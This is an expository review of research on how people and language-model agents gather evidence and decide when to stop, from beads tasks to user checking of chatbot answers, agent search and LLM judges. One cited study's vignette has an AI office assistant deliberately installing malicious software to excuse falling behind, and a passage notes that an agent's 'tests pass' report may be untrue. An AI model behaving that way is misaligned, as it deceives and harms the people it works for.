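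Descamps and colleagues show that this pattern can arise from unbiased mistakes. Their subjects compare the value of stopping with the value of continuing, but with a random error, known as a Fechner error. Suppose a subject should draw 20 free beads but has a 10% chance of stopping by mistake before each one. The subject will draw only 7.9 beads on average. If the subject should instead decide without drawing any beads, mistakes can only increase the number drawn. Errors therefore push the average down when the best number is high and up when it is low, even if the subject has no bias towards gathering too much or too little evidence.

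Uncertainty about the odds may also explain how much evidence people gather. Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022), in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, analysed a decision maker who has a set of possible priors and judges each plan by its worst case. Compared with a Bayesian, this person tends to gather evidence for too long when the uncertainty is modest and may stop too early when it is high. The result is theoretical, and most beads tasks tell subjects the odds, so it probably applies better to decisions where nobody can state a prior.

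### Sampling before a gamble

In studies of "decisions from experience", people sample as much as they like before choosing between two unknown gambles. The subject sees two buttons, one for each gamble. Pressing a button shows one outcome drawn from that gamble. Presses are free, though they take time. When ready, the subject chooses one gamble to play once for real money. The experimenter records the number of presses and the final choice. Good's theorem implies that, when presses are free, more of them can't make the subject's choice worse on average.

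Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) found that people stop sampling early. Their subjects sampled about 15 times in total, or seven or eight times per option. One problem offered 3 points for certain or a 10% chance of 32 points. Someone who tries the risky option seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the 32 points. Of those who learned by sampling, 20% chose the risky option, compared with 48% of those who read a description.

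Attaallah and colleagues count small samples in a similar card task as under-sampling, but subjects who sample too little may lose little by it. The risky gamble is worth 3.2 points on average and the safe one 3, so a subject who never sees the 32-point outcome and picks the safe gamble gives up only 0.2 points on average. The subject can't know this before sampling, though, and seven presses would be much too few if the rare outcome were a disaster.

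### Searching a table of attributes

Mouselab is a computer program for studying how people compare products. The subject sees a table with a row for each option and a column for each attribute, such as price or size. Each entry is hidden in a box that opens when the subject points at it or clicks it. The program records which boxes the subject opens, in what order and for how long, so researchers learn where people look as well as when they stop. Opening a box may cost money, or the subject may have little time.

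Xavier Gabaix, David Laibson and colleagues (2006) used this method to test a model they called directed cognition. At each moment, the decision maker looks for the boxes with the highest expected gain per unit of cost, and calculates that gain as if this search were the last. Let *g* be the gap between an option and its best rival, and let σ be the standard deviation of what its hidden boxes could add. If the uncertainty is normal, the expected gain from opening them is

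σφ(*g*/σ) − *g*Φ(−*g*/σ),

where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative normal probability. With σ at 20, the boxes are worth about 4.0 if the option is 10 behind and only 0.6 if it is 30 behind. At a cost of 1, the decision maker should open them in the first case and not in the second.

In the first experiment, each search cost money and the optimal policy was known. In the second, subjects compared many options under time pressure, a problem too large to solve exactly. Directed cognition predicted the general pattern of search in both. Where its predictions clearly differed from those of full rationality, people's behaviour was closer to directed cognition. People seem to weigh costs against benefits but not to look very far ahead. In the running example, an evaluator who weighed the costs and benefits of one test at a time would never start testing.

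### What the number of draws leaves open

In the fish task, a subject may decide which lake the fish come from after seeing only one. Psychologists call a decision after one or two draws "jumping to conclusions", and it is more common among people with delusions. But it can have at least four causes: the subject may find each draw burdensome, choose at random, misjudge what a fish indicates about the lake, or want to finish.

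Michael Moutoussis and colleagues (2011) separated some of these causes with a model that has two parameters for each person. One is a subjective cost of sampling, which replaces the experimenter's price in the value equations, and the other is a noise parameter *T*. The probability of an action with value *Q* is proportional to exp(*Q*/*T*). A subject with a small *T* nearly always takes the best action, while one with a very large *T* picks almost at random among the three actions (naming either lake or asking for another fish).

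Subjective cost and random noise in choices can produce the same draw count. In the 60/40 task at 5 points a fish, a perfectly consistent subject stops at the first fish if each one feels like it costs more than about 6.5 points, which takes only 1.5 points' worth of boredom on top of the charge. A completely random subject stops with probability two-thirds after each fish, and so draws 1.5 fish on average. The consistent subject always names the lake that matches the first fish, while the random one names the other lake half the time. The model can therefore separate cost from noise, but only if it is fitted to every choice and not just the draw count.

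Studies using this model have reached different conclusions. Moutoussis and colleagues applied it to patients with long-standing schizophrenia and found that noise explained their early decisions better than cost did. Ermakova and colleagues studied 31 people with early symptoms of psychosis and 31 healthy volunteers. The patients drew fewer fish overall, but the gap shrank as fish became more expensive. When fish were free, the patients' estimated cost of sampling was clearly higher (*p* = 0.007), while the evidence for a difference in noise was weaker (*p* = 0.07).

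Noise could still be a partial cause. Each block had only ten rounds, so to get usable estimates, the analysis assumed that the members of each group came from one common distribution. The two studies also used different tasks and patients. Ermakova and colleagues suggest that cost may matter more early in the illness and noise later, which would explain both results, but confirming this would require following the same patients over time.

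A high estimated cost also does not identify the source of that cost, which may be boredom, fatigue, mental effort or embarrassment at needing more help. *Boosting Serotonin Increases Information Gathering by Reducing Subjective Cognitive Costs* attributes a change in sampling to this parameter, using a grid of 25 cards like the boxes in the Information Sampling Task. Even there, the cost was estimated from the subjects' choices, not reported by them.

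Misread odds are harder to separate from cost. *Environmental uncertainty and the advantage of impulsive choice strategies* (Burk and Averbeck, 2023) points out that a wrong estimate of what will happen next can be mathematically indistinguishable from placing a low value on future rewards. The same problem arises in the fish task. At 5 points a fish, the best lead is two for both 60/40 and 80/20 lakes, so a subject who mistakes one kind for the other still stops at the same point. At 1 point a fish and with no limit on draws, the best lead is six for 60/40 lakes and four for 80/20 lakes. A subject who mistakes a 60/40 lake for an 80/20 lake then stops at a lead of four, as does one who reads the odds correctly but feels that each fish costs 2 points. An experimenter can tell these two subjects apart by asking how sure they are after each fish.

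Burk and Averbeck also simulated players who misjudged how informative each bead would be. When the beads were less informative than expected, an impatient player earned more than a patient one, because the patient player kept paying for weak evidence. People who have learned to distrust what they are told might therefore have a good reason to stop early.

Attaallah and colleagues describe the view that people aim for the most reward per minute, not per round. If a round lasts as long as the subject keeps drawing beads, each draw delays the next chance to earn a reward. A researcher who counts only points will then see under-sampling even when the subject is using time sensibly. People also differ in how they trade speed against accuracy. In *Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity*, some participants decided quickly and accepted more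 errors, while others took longer and were right more often.

Deciding early on one task is weak evidence about how someone will gather information elsewhere. Banca and colleagues compared 30 binge drinkers with 30 healthy volunteers on two of the standard tasks. The binge drinkers drew fewer beads from 80/20 jars but opened about as many boxes as the volunteers in the Information Sampling Task. If a tendency to decide early were one stable trait, they should have opened fewer boxes too.

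### Setting and instructions

Klevjer and Pfuhl (2023), in *The Effect of Situational Experiment Conditions on Hasty Decision Making*, examined whether the test situation changes how early people decide. They compared four samples of Norwegian students, 336 in all. Two samples saw plain urns with an 85/15 mix. The other two read a story about a fisherman at one of two ponds with an 80/20 mix, and estimated the probabilities after every fish. Klevjer and Pfuhl analysed only the first round of each task.

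| Version | Setting | Average draws | Decided after one or two draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urns | Alone in a room | 4.5 | 25% |
| Urns | In groups of 6–10 | 5.3 | 47% |
| Fishing story | In groups of 6–10 | 3.5 | 40% |
| Fishing story | Alone, online | 3.3 | 45% |

In the urn version of the task, the share of hasty deciders was almost twice as high in groups, although the average number of draws did not differ significantly. Klevjer and Pfuhl suggest that students in a group may hear others finishing or assume that quick decisions are good ones. In the fishing version, the setting made no significant difference.

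The comparison does not isolate the effect of the setting, because Klevjer and Pfuhl recruited the samples at different times and did not assign people to them at random. The students tested alone with urns were paid about $15 for turning up, while the rest earned course credit. Even so, a gap this large matters for clinical studies that test patients alone and healthy students in groups, or the other way round. Klevjer and Pfuhl cite a meta-analysis of 35 studies, only three of which clearly reported the test conditions.

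Some students given the fishing story may have decided early in the hope of leaving sooner. Everyone had to watch all ten fish no matter when they decided, but the students did not know this beforehand.

The usual cutoff of two draws also doesn't depend on how strong the evidence is. Two beads of the same colour from 85/15 urns make the matching urn 97% likely, while two from 60/40 urns make it only 69% likely. Someone who stops after two draws with the 85/15 urns may therefore have enough evidence to decide.

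### Stopping at a welcome answer

People may also want a particular answer to be true. In an experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992), students tested their saliva for an enzyme deficiency that the researchers had made up. They dipped a paper strip in the saliva and waited for it to change colour. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed. Some students believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. The second group waited longer before accepting that the test was over, and more of them repeated it.

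This behaviour may be partly rational. Healthy students have good reason to doubt a sudden diagnosis, and under Wald's rule an unlikely hypothesis needs more evidence. But a missed illness may do more harm than a false alarm, which would be a reason to double-check the good result.

Filip Gesiarz, Donal Cahill and Tali Sharot (2019) tested the effect with payments for accuracy. Subjects watched a stream of evidence about which of two states they were in. One state brought them more money than the other, but they couldn't influence which one they were in, so their best plan was to judge correctly. They still concluded too often that they were in the better-paying state, and did so sooner and on weaker evidence. A model with both an initial leaning towards that state and a biased reading of the evidence fitted their choices better than a model with only one of these.

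Unequal stopping, such as retesting only after a bad result, changes how often a test misleads people. Suppose a medical test misses 10% of people who are ill. If everyone who gets a bad result repeats the test once and believes a good result from either test, 19% of ill people will wrongly think they are healthy, as long as the two errors are independent. Counting both results would avoid this problem.

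People also overestimate how much information they will use before forming an opinion. Nadav Klein and Ed O'Brien (2018) found this consistently in seven studies, on subjects ranging from new foods to political candidates and possible spouses. This led people to pay too much for long trial periods, much of which came after they had made up their minds. A buyer who pays for evidence one piece at a time can stop paying once they have decided.

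## How people gather evidence about an AI before relying on it or blaming it

A user who gets an answer from an AI system faces a small version of the evaluator's problem. The user can accept the answer at once or first check it by opening a link, running a search or redoing a sum, which usually takes time and effort.

### When a check is worth the effort

Suppose the user will rely on the answer unless a check turns up an error. Checking is then worthwhile if

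*q* × *d* × *L* > *e*,

where *q* is the probability that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check finds an existing error, *L* is the loss that the user avoids by finding it, and *e* is the effort, measured in the same unit as the loss.

For example, a user asks a chatbot when a museum closes and thinks there is a 5% chance that the answer is wrong, which would waste a 30-minute trip. Checking the museum's website takes two minutes and would reveal nine errors in ten. The check would save 0.05 × 0.9 × 30 = 1.35 minutes on average, less than the two minutes it takes, so the user should not check. Someone with a two-hour trip would save 5.4 minutes on average, so they should check.

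Researchers usually measure over-reliance as the share of an AI's wrong answers that people accept. The first user scores 100%, the worst possible result, despite making the right choice every time. To tell whether a high score reflects bad judgement, researchers also need a rough idea of how much effort checking would have taken and how much it would have helped.

The inequality leaves out what each check teaches the user about how often the chatbot is wrong. This knowledge helps with later questions, so a new user has a reason to check more often than the inequality alone would justify.

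### How long to keep checking

Many checks have no natural end, because the user can always read a draft more carefully. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats this as a search. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − exp(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. Let *c* be the loss from a missed error and *R* the cost of repairing one that the user finds, both in minutes. The first minute of checking pays for itself only if *q* is above

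*q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*),

and above that threshold the user should check for κ ln(*q*/*q*†) minutes.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed error wastes 600, so the threshold is about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the user should check each one for about 12 minutes, even though 0.85% of the drafts will still contain an error. With a better AI that makes errors in 2% of drafts, the best checking time falls to about 4 minutes, but the user still misses an error in 0.85% of drafts. Until the error rate falls below the threshold, a better AI saves this user time without making the finished work more accurate.

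A user who thinks the error rate is 1% when it is really 10% will check for less than a minute. This saves about 12 minutes per draft at first, but the user misses more errors and ends up with an average net loss of 33.5 minutes. A user who overestimates the error rate by the same factor loses 7 minutes. These figures depend on the exponential formula, but Lijo proves that, whatever the formula, trusting an AI too much never leads to longer checking or fewer missed errors.

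To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.85%, the user would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors. Few people will do that much checking, and some would like to be told the rate. A respondent quoted in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) wanted to know "how frequently AI is wrong", which is *q*. Another complained that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI". The complaint is fair when checking an answer takes as long as working it out alone.

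### Over-reliance as a choice

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefits of doing so. Researchers had often blamed over-reliance on cognitive biases or misplaced trust. The team tested its explanation in five experiments with 731 people in total.

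Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw an explanation, such as the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would notice the mistake.

The first experiment, with 340 people, varied the size of the maze. When people saw only the suggestion, they accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the path made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the hardest ones, where it saved the most work. In the second experiment, some people got the path as a list of written directions ("left, up, right"), which is harder to follow. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the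 highlighted path. In the third, one version turned the path blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw that version accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw it.

In the fourth experiment, 114 participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions at 50 cents. If one suggestion in five is wrong, even a perfect check is worth at most 0.2 cents at the low reward and 10 cents at the high one. At the experiments' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, participants would earn those amounts in 0.6 and 30 seconds, so anyone working only for the money had almost no reason to check at the low reward.

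In the last experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations when they were easier to follow or the maze was harder. All these results fit the cost-benefit account well. But Vasconcelos and colleagues used the final answers to infer whether people had checked, so they could not tell a person who skipped the check from one who followed the path carelessly. A clearer explanation also makes checking easier and more likely to succeed, which changes two terms of the inequality at once. The explanations were also unusually helpful, since a chatbot's explanation of a false claim may contain no visible mistake.

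### What people do when they can look things up

More recent experiments directly record how people check an AI's answers. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in the answer or use a search panel, which took time but no money, and the researchers logged both.

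In a study by Villavicencio and colleagues, participants who had no information about the model's uncertainty opened links on an estimated 56% of questions and searched the web on 34%. A second group, who saw a diagram of the model's reasoning with an uncertainty score for each step, opened links on 32% of questions and searched on 25%. The drop in searches is fairly consistent across the paper's analyses, but the link figures are not. When the researchers split the second group's results by whether the model was right, they report links opened on 12% and 20% of questions, which cannot average 32%.

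The group with the diagram checked less but was about as accurate, at 65% against 66%. The checks may not have helped much, because the researchers had chosen questions that a popular search engine could not easily answer. The diagram also has a weakness as a substitute for checking, because its uncertainty scores came from the same model as the answers, and such models often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

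Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a browser extension to log the pages that 199 people visited while answering six factual questions. A chatbot had already suggested an answer to each question, and three of the six suggestions were wrong. Checking was again free. Some participants checked every answer and others checked none. Their existing attitudes to chatbots predicted whether they checked better than anything about the answer itself.

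The inequality can produce this pattern even when users think about each question. Yazan and colleagues made the right and wrong answers similar in form. A user who cannot tell them apart has the same *q* for every question and, if the stakes and the effort are also the same, should check every answer or none.

Some people always checked, probably because they wanted to do the task properly or thought the questions were too hard for a chatbot. Money can hardly explain it. A right answer earned an extra 10 pence, and half of the suggestions were wrong, so a perfect check was worth at most 5 pence on average. At the study's pay of £12.50 an hour, that is about 14 seconds of work.

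Some of the checks were also poor evidence. The researchers had taken the wrong answers from misleading search results. Visiting ordinary websites did not predict higher accuracy, although consulting another AI source did. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was friendly. The friendly answers were the neutral ones rewritten, so friendliness was no evidence of whether an answer was right (a likelihood ratio of 1) and should have made no difference.

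*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), which compares several chatbots, reports even less checking. Among ChatGPT users, the rate of hovering over a source was about 22% and the rate of clicking on one was about 12%. Both rates were below 25% on every platform. Hovering takes less effort than clicking, so its higher rate fits the cost-benefit account.

People report checking more often than the click rates suggest. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a model tells them, and 51% said they do so selectively. One participant described a rule much like the inequality, saying they were more likely to check when a mistake would matter more or the answer seemed illogical. People may overstate how much they check, but the click rates come from different people and tasks, and a user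 can check an answer without clicking its links.

Neither Villavicencio and colleagues nor Yazan and colleagues can say whether their participants checked too much or too little. In a beads task, the experimenter sets the price of each bead and can calculate the best number to draw, but in these studies each participant put their own value on the time and effort of checking. Participants also did not know in advance that half of the answers were wrong. Someone used to a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time could reasonably have checked much less than the true error rate warranted.

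### Trust as a running sum

In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) modelled the choice between an AI and a human adviser as a process of gathering evidence. They gave 102 Colombian university students 30 short stories, each about someone who needed either facts or personal advice. For each story, the student moved a slider towards an AI or a human, and the software recorded the slider's position and the time taken.

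Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas fitted a drift-diffusion model, a close relative of Wald's test. In this model, a noisy running sum of evidence moves until it reaches one of two boundaries, here "AI" and "human". The drift rate is the sum's average speed and direction, the distance between the boundaries represents caution, and the starting point represents an initial leaning. The average drift was −1.26 for factual questions, towards the AI, and +0.70 for social ones, towards the human. The starting point was 0.52, where 0.5 is neutral. They concluded that the students had little initial bias and that their preferences came from how fast they accumulated evidence for each adviser.

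The model partly builds in that conclusion. In the model, the drift and the boundaries could vary from story to story, but the starting point was the same for all of them, so it could not have accounted for the difference between factual and social questions. The researchers also took the strong correlation between drift rates and slider positions (0.74 on average) as support for the model, but the choices used to estimate the drift came from those same slider movements.

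The task has more basic limits as a measure of search. The students had nothing to look up, so the "evidence" in the model was whatever came to mind. They also had no right answer to find and no money at stake. The AI was always on the left, so a habit of moving the slider one way would look like a preference for one adviser. A slow response may reflect a long story or an awkward slider rather than careful thought. The study measured which adviser students said they would prefer, so it doesn't show how much they would find out before trusting one.

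### Judging all AIs by one

A person may also judge an AI by what a different AI has done. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested this in two experiments, with 720 and 684 people. Participants read about an office assistant, either an AI or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with work. In the other, it installed ordinary software. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant, and others in its group, were to do various immoral things.

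| Group rated | After the ordinary act | After the immoral act | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In the first experiment, people generalised from both the AI and the human assistant, with no significant difference between the two. In the second, they generalised from one AI to all AIs, but not from one human to all humans. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but it applies only to the change in ratings. Even after reading about the immoral AI, people thought AIs in general were less likely than humans in general to act immorally.

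The larger change could be a fair inference. Suppose a person's opinion of a group is equivalent to *n* known cases, of which a share *s* were bad. One more bad case raises the share to (*ns* + 1)/(*n* + 1). If the person knows 1,000 humans and 40% of them have behaved badly, the new share is 40.06%. If the person's opinion of AIs is equivalent to only four cases and the share is 10%, the new share is 28%. Someone with little experience of AIs should therefore change their opinion more after a single example, even if they hold AIs and humans to the same standard. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people may lack stable expectations of AIs and may see them as more similar to one another than humans are.

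AIs can also be alike in a way that humans are not, because thousands of users may be talking to copies of one model. Let *w* be the probability that a second AI shares the design flaw behind the first one's act. If a system with the flaw misbehaves in 60% of similar situations and one without it in 2%, the second AI will misbehave with probability

0.60*w* + 0.02(1 − *w*).

For an exact copy, *w* is 1 and the probability is 60%. For an unrelated system with *w* at 5%, the probability is 4.9%. It is therefore reasonable for a user to become wary of every copy of the same chatbot, but probably excessive to become equally wary of all AIs. As with copied judges, ten misbehaving copies of one model provide little more evidence about other designs than a single copy does.

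Manoli and colleagues' participants did not learn whether the assistant shared a design with any other AI, so their ratings cannot show whether they generalised too much. An experiment could test this by telling some participants that a second AI runs on the same model and others that it does not. People who reason well should generalise much more when told the model is the same.

### Blame without a search

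Studies have produced conflicting results on whether people blame AIs more than humans. Manoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Hong in which 248 people read about car accidents and blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver. They also describe one by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people blamed an AI less than a human or a company for a decision that caused harm.

These comparisons use ratings of written stories and don't measure how people search for evidence. Manoli and colleagues even told readers in their story that the assistant had acted on purpose, which is often the hardest thing to establish in a real case. Two people may give an AI the same rating even if one would have blamed it immediately and the other would have asked to see the activity logs first.

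An experimenter could test whether people seek different amounts of evidence before blaming an AI than before blaming a human. The experimenter would describe the same harmful act as committed by either an AI or a human, offer further evidence at a fixed price per item, and count how many items people buy before assigning blame. Unequal counts would not prove a double standard, because the same item may be more informative in one case than in the other. For instance, a record of earlier behaviour could reveal more about an AI if the record came from thousands of copies of the same model.

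## How language models gather evidence and decide to stop

Language models also gather evidence, for instance when a user asks one to research a question or an evaluator uses one as a judge. To do this well, a model must choose what to sample, draw the right inference from the results, and stop at the right time. A model can do one of these well without doing the others well. When investigating a server failure, it might open the right logs and read them correctly but keep opening more after the cause is clear, or it might stop early and name a cause that the logs only suggest. The final answer alone does not show which ability failed, so several recent experiments measure them separately.

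### A game with four buttons

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used a game to separate sampling from inference. The player sees four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show it 50% of the time. The player presses one button per round for between 2 and 15 rounds, then names the biased one. Up to three buttons may be unavailable in each round.

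Suppose a player with two rounds presses button A first and sees red. There is now a 37.5% chance that A is the biased button, and a 20.8% chance for each of the others. If the player presses A again, the chance of naming the right button rises to 44.2%. If the player presses B instead, the chance stays at 37.5%, because even a red from B only makes A and B equally likely. That second press is worth nothing, like the single test in the running example. Guiomar and colleagues calculated that the best policy at every game length is to press the available button most likely to be biased each round, and to name the most likely button at the end. A player who does this is right 67.8% of the time.

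To see where other players fell short, the researchers calculated how often an ideal reasoner would have named the right button from the results of each player's presses. The sampling loss is the gap between 67.8% and the ideal reasoner's score, and the inference loss is the gap between the ideal reasoner's score and the player's own.

The 46 people who completed the study played 100 games each and were right about 61% of the time, roughly as often as the best model. They lost 1.5 percentage points through poor sampling and 5.8 through poor inference. Models using extended reasoning, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, lost more through sampling (5.1 points) than through inference (2.9). In the eight models that played with both low and high reasoning effort, the extra reasoning cut the inference loss by 10.9 points but the sampling loss by only 3.0. Every model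 lost more through sampling than people did, although in one case the difference was not statistically significant.

More thinking about which button to press does not seem to be the solution, because one open model, gpt-oss-20b, already used about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on sampling rounds and 2,000 to 5,000 on final choices. Models sometimes wasted a round by choosing an unavailable button, which the human version of the game did not allow. These errors explain little of the pattern, since excluding the games where they occurred leaves reductions of 10.4 and 3.9 points.

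The game does not test stopping, because presses were free and the experimenters set the number of rounds. Neither people nor models had to decide whether another press was worthwhile.

### Searching a source that has failed

An agent, meaning a model that can use tools over several steps, has good reason to stop when its search tool returns only irrelevant text. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested whether agents respond to this. Each question required facts from two of the ten paragraphs the agent could search, and the agent had eight actions per question, including the final answer.

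The researchers made the search fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from other questions. The search always worked in one version and always failed in another. In three more, it recovered after one, two or three failures, and in the last, it failed from the third result on. An agent therefore could not do well by always leaving at the first bad result or by never leaving.

After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the result had been useful. This exchange stayed in the copy, so it could not affect the search. Every model with recorded judgements called a failing source's results useless between 97% and 100% of the time. Most of them also recognised a helpful paragraph when they first found one, so they were not calling everything useless.

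Five of the seven agents usually kept searching after five useless results in a row, giving an answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, reached this point on 284 questions. It answered only one of them when left alone, but got 114 right when the researchers forced it to answer.

The agents may have expected further searches to succeed, so the researchers also asked them to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. The small models erred in different directions, and they often did not act on their own estimates. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering at 595 decision points, but it answered at only 32 of them.

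A better defence of the agents is that, as far as they were told, searching had no downside. The basic instructions mentioned neither the limit on actions nor that a missing answer would count as wrong. Extra evidence cannot hurt an ideal reasoner when there is no penalty for gathering it, so continuing to search was not clearly a mistake. The versions that stated a budget or a price are therefore a fairer test of whether agents stop at the right time.

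### What makes an agent stop

An agent that always answers at the sixth step can appear to respond to evidence, because useless results pile up over time. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared decisions at the same step. Their time-matched contrast is the probability of answering when every result so far was useless, minus the probability when the latest result was useless but an earlier one was useful. The contrast is zero for an agent that stops based only on the step number and positive for one that gives up on a failing source.

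A score below zero means that the agent is more likely to answer after finding something useful, which can be sensible. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of each additional useless result separately. In unaided models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), each additional useless result lowered the chance of answering by one or two percentage points, when it should have raised it.

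The table gives results for two open models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The success rates are averages over the six versions of the search.

| Condition | Qwen3-8B: right answers | Qwen3-8B: contrast | Qwen3-32B: right answers | Qwen3-32B: contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 44.8% | −0.06 | 50.9% | −0.07 |
| Stated budget of eight actions | 46.4% | −0.20 | 58.1% | 0.00 |
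| Stated budget and price per search | 45.8% | −0.19 | 57.5% | +0.09 |
| Stopping rule in words | 43.9% | −0.18 | 52.6% | +0.08 |
| Enforced stop | 47.4% | +0.33 | 57.2% | +0.33 |

When the researchers stated the budget, the three smallest models answered more often, but on a failing source more than half of their answers came on the last action allowed, such as the sixteenth in a budget of 16. They made about twice as many searches but were right no more often. The extra searches waste money for anyone who pays per search.

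The researchers then deducted 0.05 points for each search and gave 1 point for a right answer. The three smallest models still waited for the deadline. If the source never recovers, the sixth and seventh searches reduce the score by 0.10 points in total and return nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question once it knew about the deduction, and it was right about five percentage points more often than under the enforced stop, but it answered just as readily whether or not the source had been failing for long. Telling an agent about a deduction can therefore improve its results without making its decision to stop depend on the evidence.

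Telling the agents to answer after five useless results worked only partly. Another version showed the small models a running count of useless results, in case they had lost track, but they still did not stop when it reached five. In its reasoning mode, Qwen3-32B stopped much earlier, but often too early. When the source recovered after two failures, the model answered 47% of questions before seeing any real result.

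Taking the decision to stop away from the agent did work. After five consecutive useless results, the program running the agent removed the search tools and left only the option to give a final answer. This raised average success by 2.6 to 9.7 points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. An enforced stop produces a positive contrast by design, so the rise in right answers is the informative result. In the three smallest models, success rates were 1.1 to 2.9 points lower when equally frequent random signals triggered the stop instead. A simple check of how many words the result shared with the question worked about as well as the agent's own judgement, so an operator could easily add such a rule.

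The limit of five suits these sources, which recovered after three failures at most. If a working search always returned something useful, four useless results at the start would be enough for anyone who knew the six versions to be certain that the source would never recover. In an extra test where the source recovered after five failures, the enforced stop lowered Qwen3-8B's success by 21 points. Like the boundaries of Wald's test, the limit has to reflect what the evaluator expects and how serious a mistake would be.

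Most of these findings come from small open models answering short questions. Unrelated paragraphs are also easy to spot. When the unhelpful paragraphs were on topic, the agents recognised them less reliably (76% to 97% of the time), and after five of them they still answered at most 23% of the time.

Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest model in the study, was the only unaided agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence. Its contrast was +0.12 on a version of the measure based on when the source began to fail. It still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced stop would have ended the search, compared with 282 of 284 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Stronger models may well stop more sensibly, but one model on 100 questions is weak evidence for this.

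### Judges that can fetch evidence

An LLM judge usually gets a closed file and returns a verdict. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write this as

verdict = *J*(*x*, *C*),

where *x* is the thing to be judged and *C* is the material supplied with it. They contrast it with a judge that can run checks of its own. This judge keeps a record *s* of what it has found. It chooses a check *a*, sees the result *o*, and updates the record:

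new *s* = *u*(*s*, *a*, *o*).

It repeats these steps until it stops, and then bases its verdict on the final record.

Suppose a coding agent reports that it has fixed a bug and that all the tests pass. A judge limited to the material it was given can only assess whether the report is plausible. If an agent that failed would write the same report, the report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help the judge tell success from failure. A judge that can run the tests gets evidence that does. Other verdicts depend on facts that are neither in the material provided nor in the judge's training, such as the current recommended dose of a drug.

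A judge given a fixed set of evidence mainly needs to draw the right inference from it, and perhaps to decline to judge when the evidence is insufficient. A judge that gathers its own evidence must also choose what to check and decide when to stop, so it can fail by checking the wrong claim, misreading a result or stopping too soon.

Some of these judges run a fixed list of checks. According to You and colleagues, others stop when several models agree, when the verdict has stopped changing, or when the evidence seems sufficient. None of these signals shows that the judge's confidence is justified. Agreement is weak evidence if the models share the same errors, as copies of one judge do. The signals also don't account for the cost of the next check or the loss from a wrong verdict. You and colleagues call it an open challenge to weigh the value of further checks against their cost.

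So far, giving judges tools or several roles has not reliably improved their scores. You et al. compared five such judges with three reasoning models that judge without tools. On RM-Bench, a test in which judges pick the better of two answers, the best tool-using judge scored 83.7% and the best model without tools 73.9%. The other four judges scored between 50.2% and 66.9%, below all three models without tools. On JudgeBench, a similar test, the best tool-using judge scored 66.7% and the best model without tools 67.7%. The systems used different underlying models, so the tools may not explain the differences. Both tests also consist of finished answers, so they are poor measures of how well a judge finds missing evidence.

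### Verdicts when the evidence is missing

A judge that cannot gather more evidence can still recognise that the evidence it has does not settle the question. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, using 300 real claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. For each claim, a judge read a packet of about eight short passages and answered "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information". One kind of packet mixed the fact-checkers' evidence with passages written for other claims, and the other contained only passages written for other claims on related topics.

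A judge with 9 billion parameters reached a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims (14%) when the relevant evidence was withheld. A 27-billion-parameter judge from the same family did so on 21 (7%).

Of the verdicts reached without the evidence, 63% from the smaller judge and 81% from the larger one matched the fact-checkers' label, so the figures above are not error rates. Some of the passages may have been relevant by chance, and a model may also have learned the answer in training. Still, a user who wants a verdict based on the file should not get one that relies on training, even if it is right.

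The larger judge may seem better at noticing that evidence is missing, but it was also more reluctant when the evidence was there.

| Judge | Verdicts with the evidence | Verdicts without it | Right verdicts with the evidence | Wrong verdicts with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 203 | 43 | 153 | 50 |
| 27 billion parameters | 146 | 21 | 118 | 28 |

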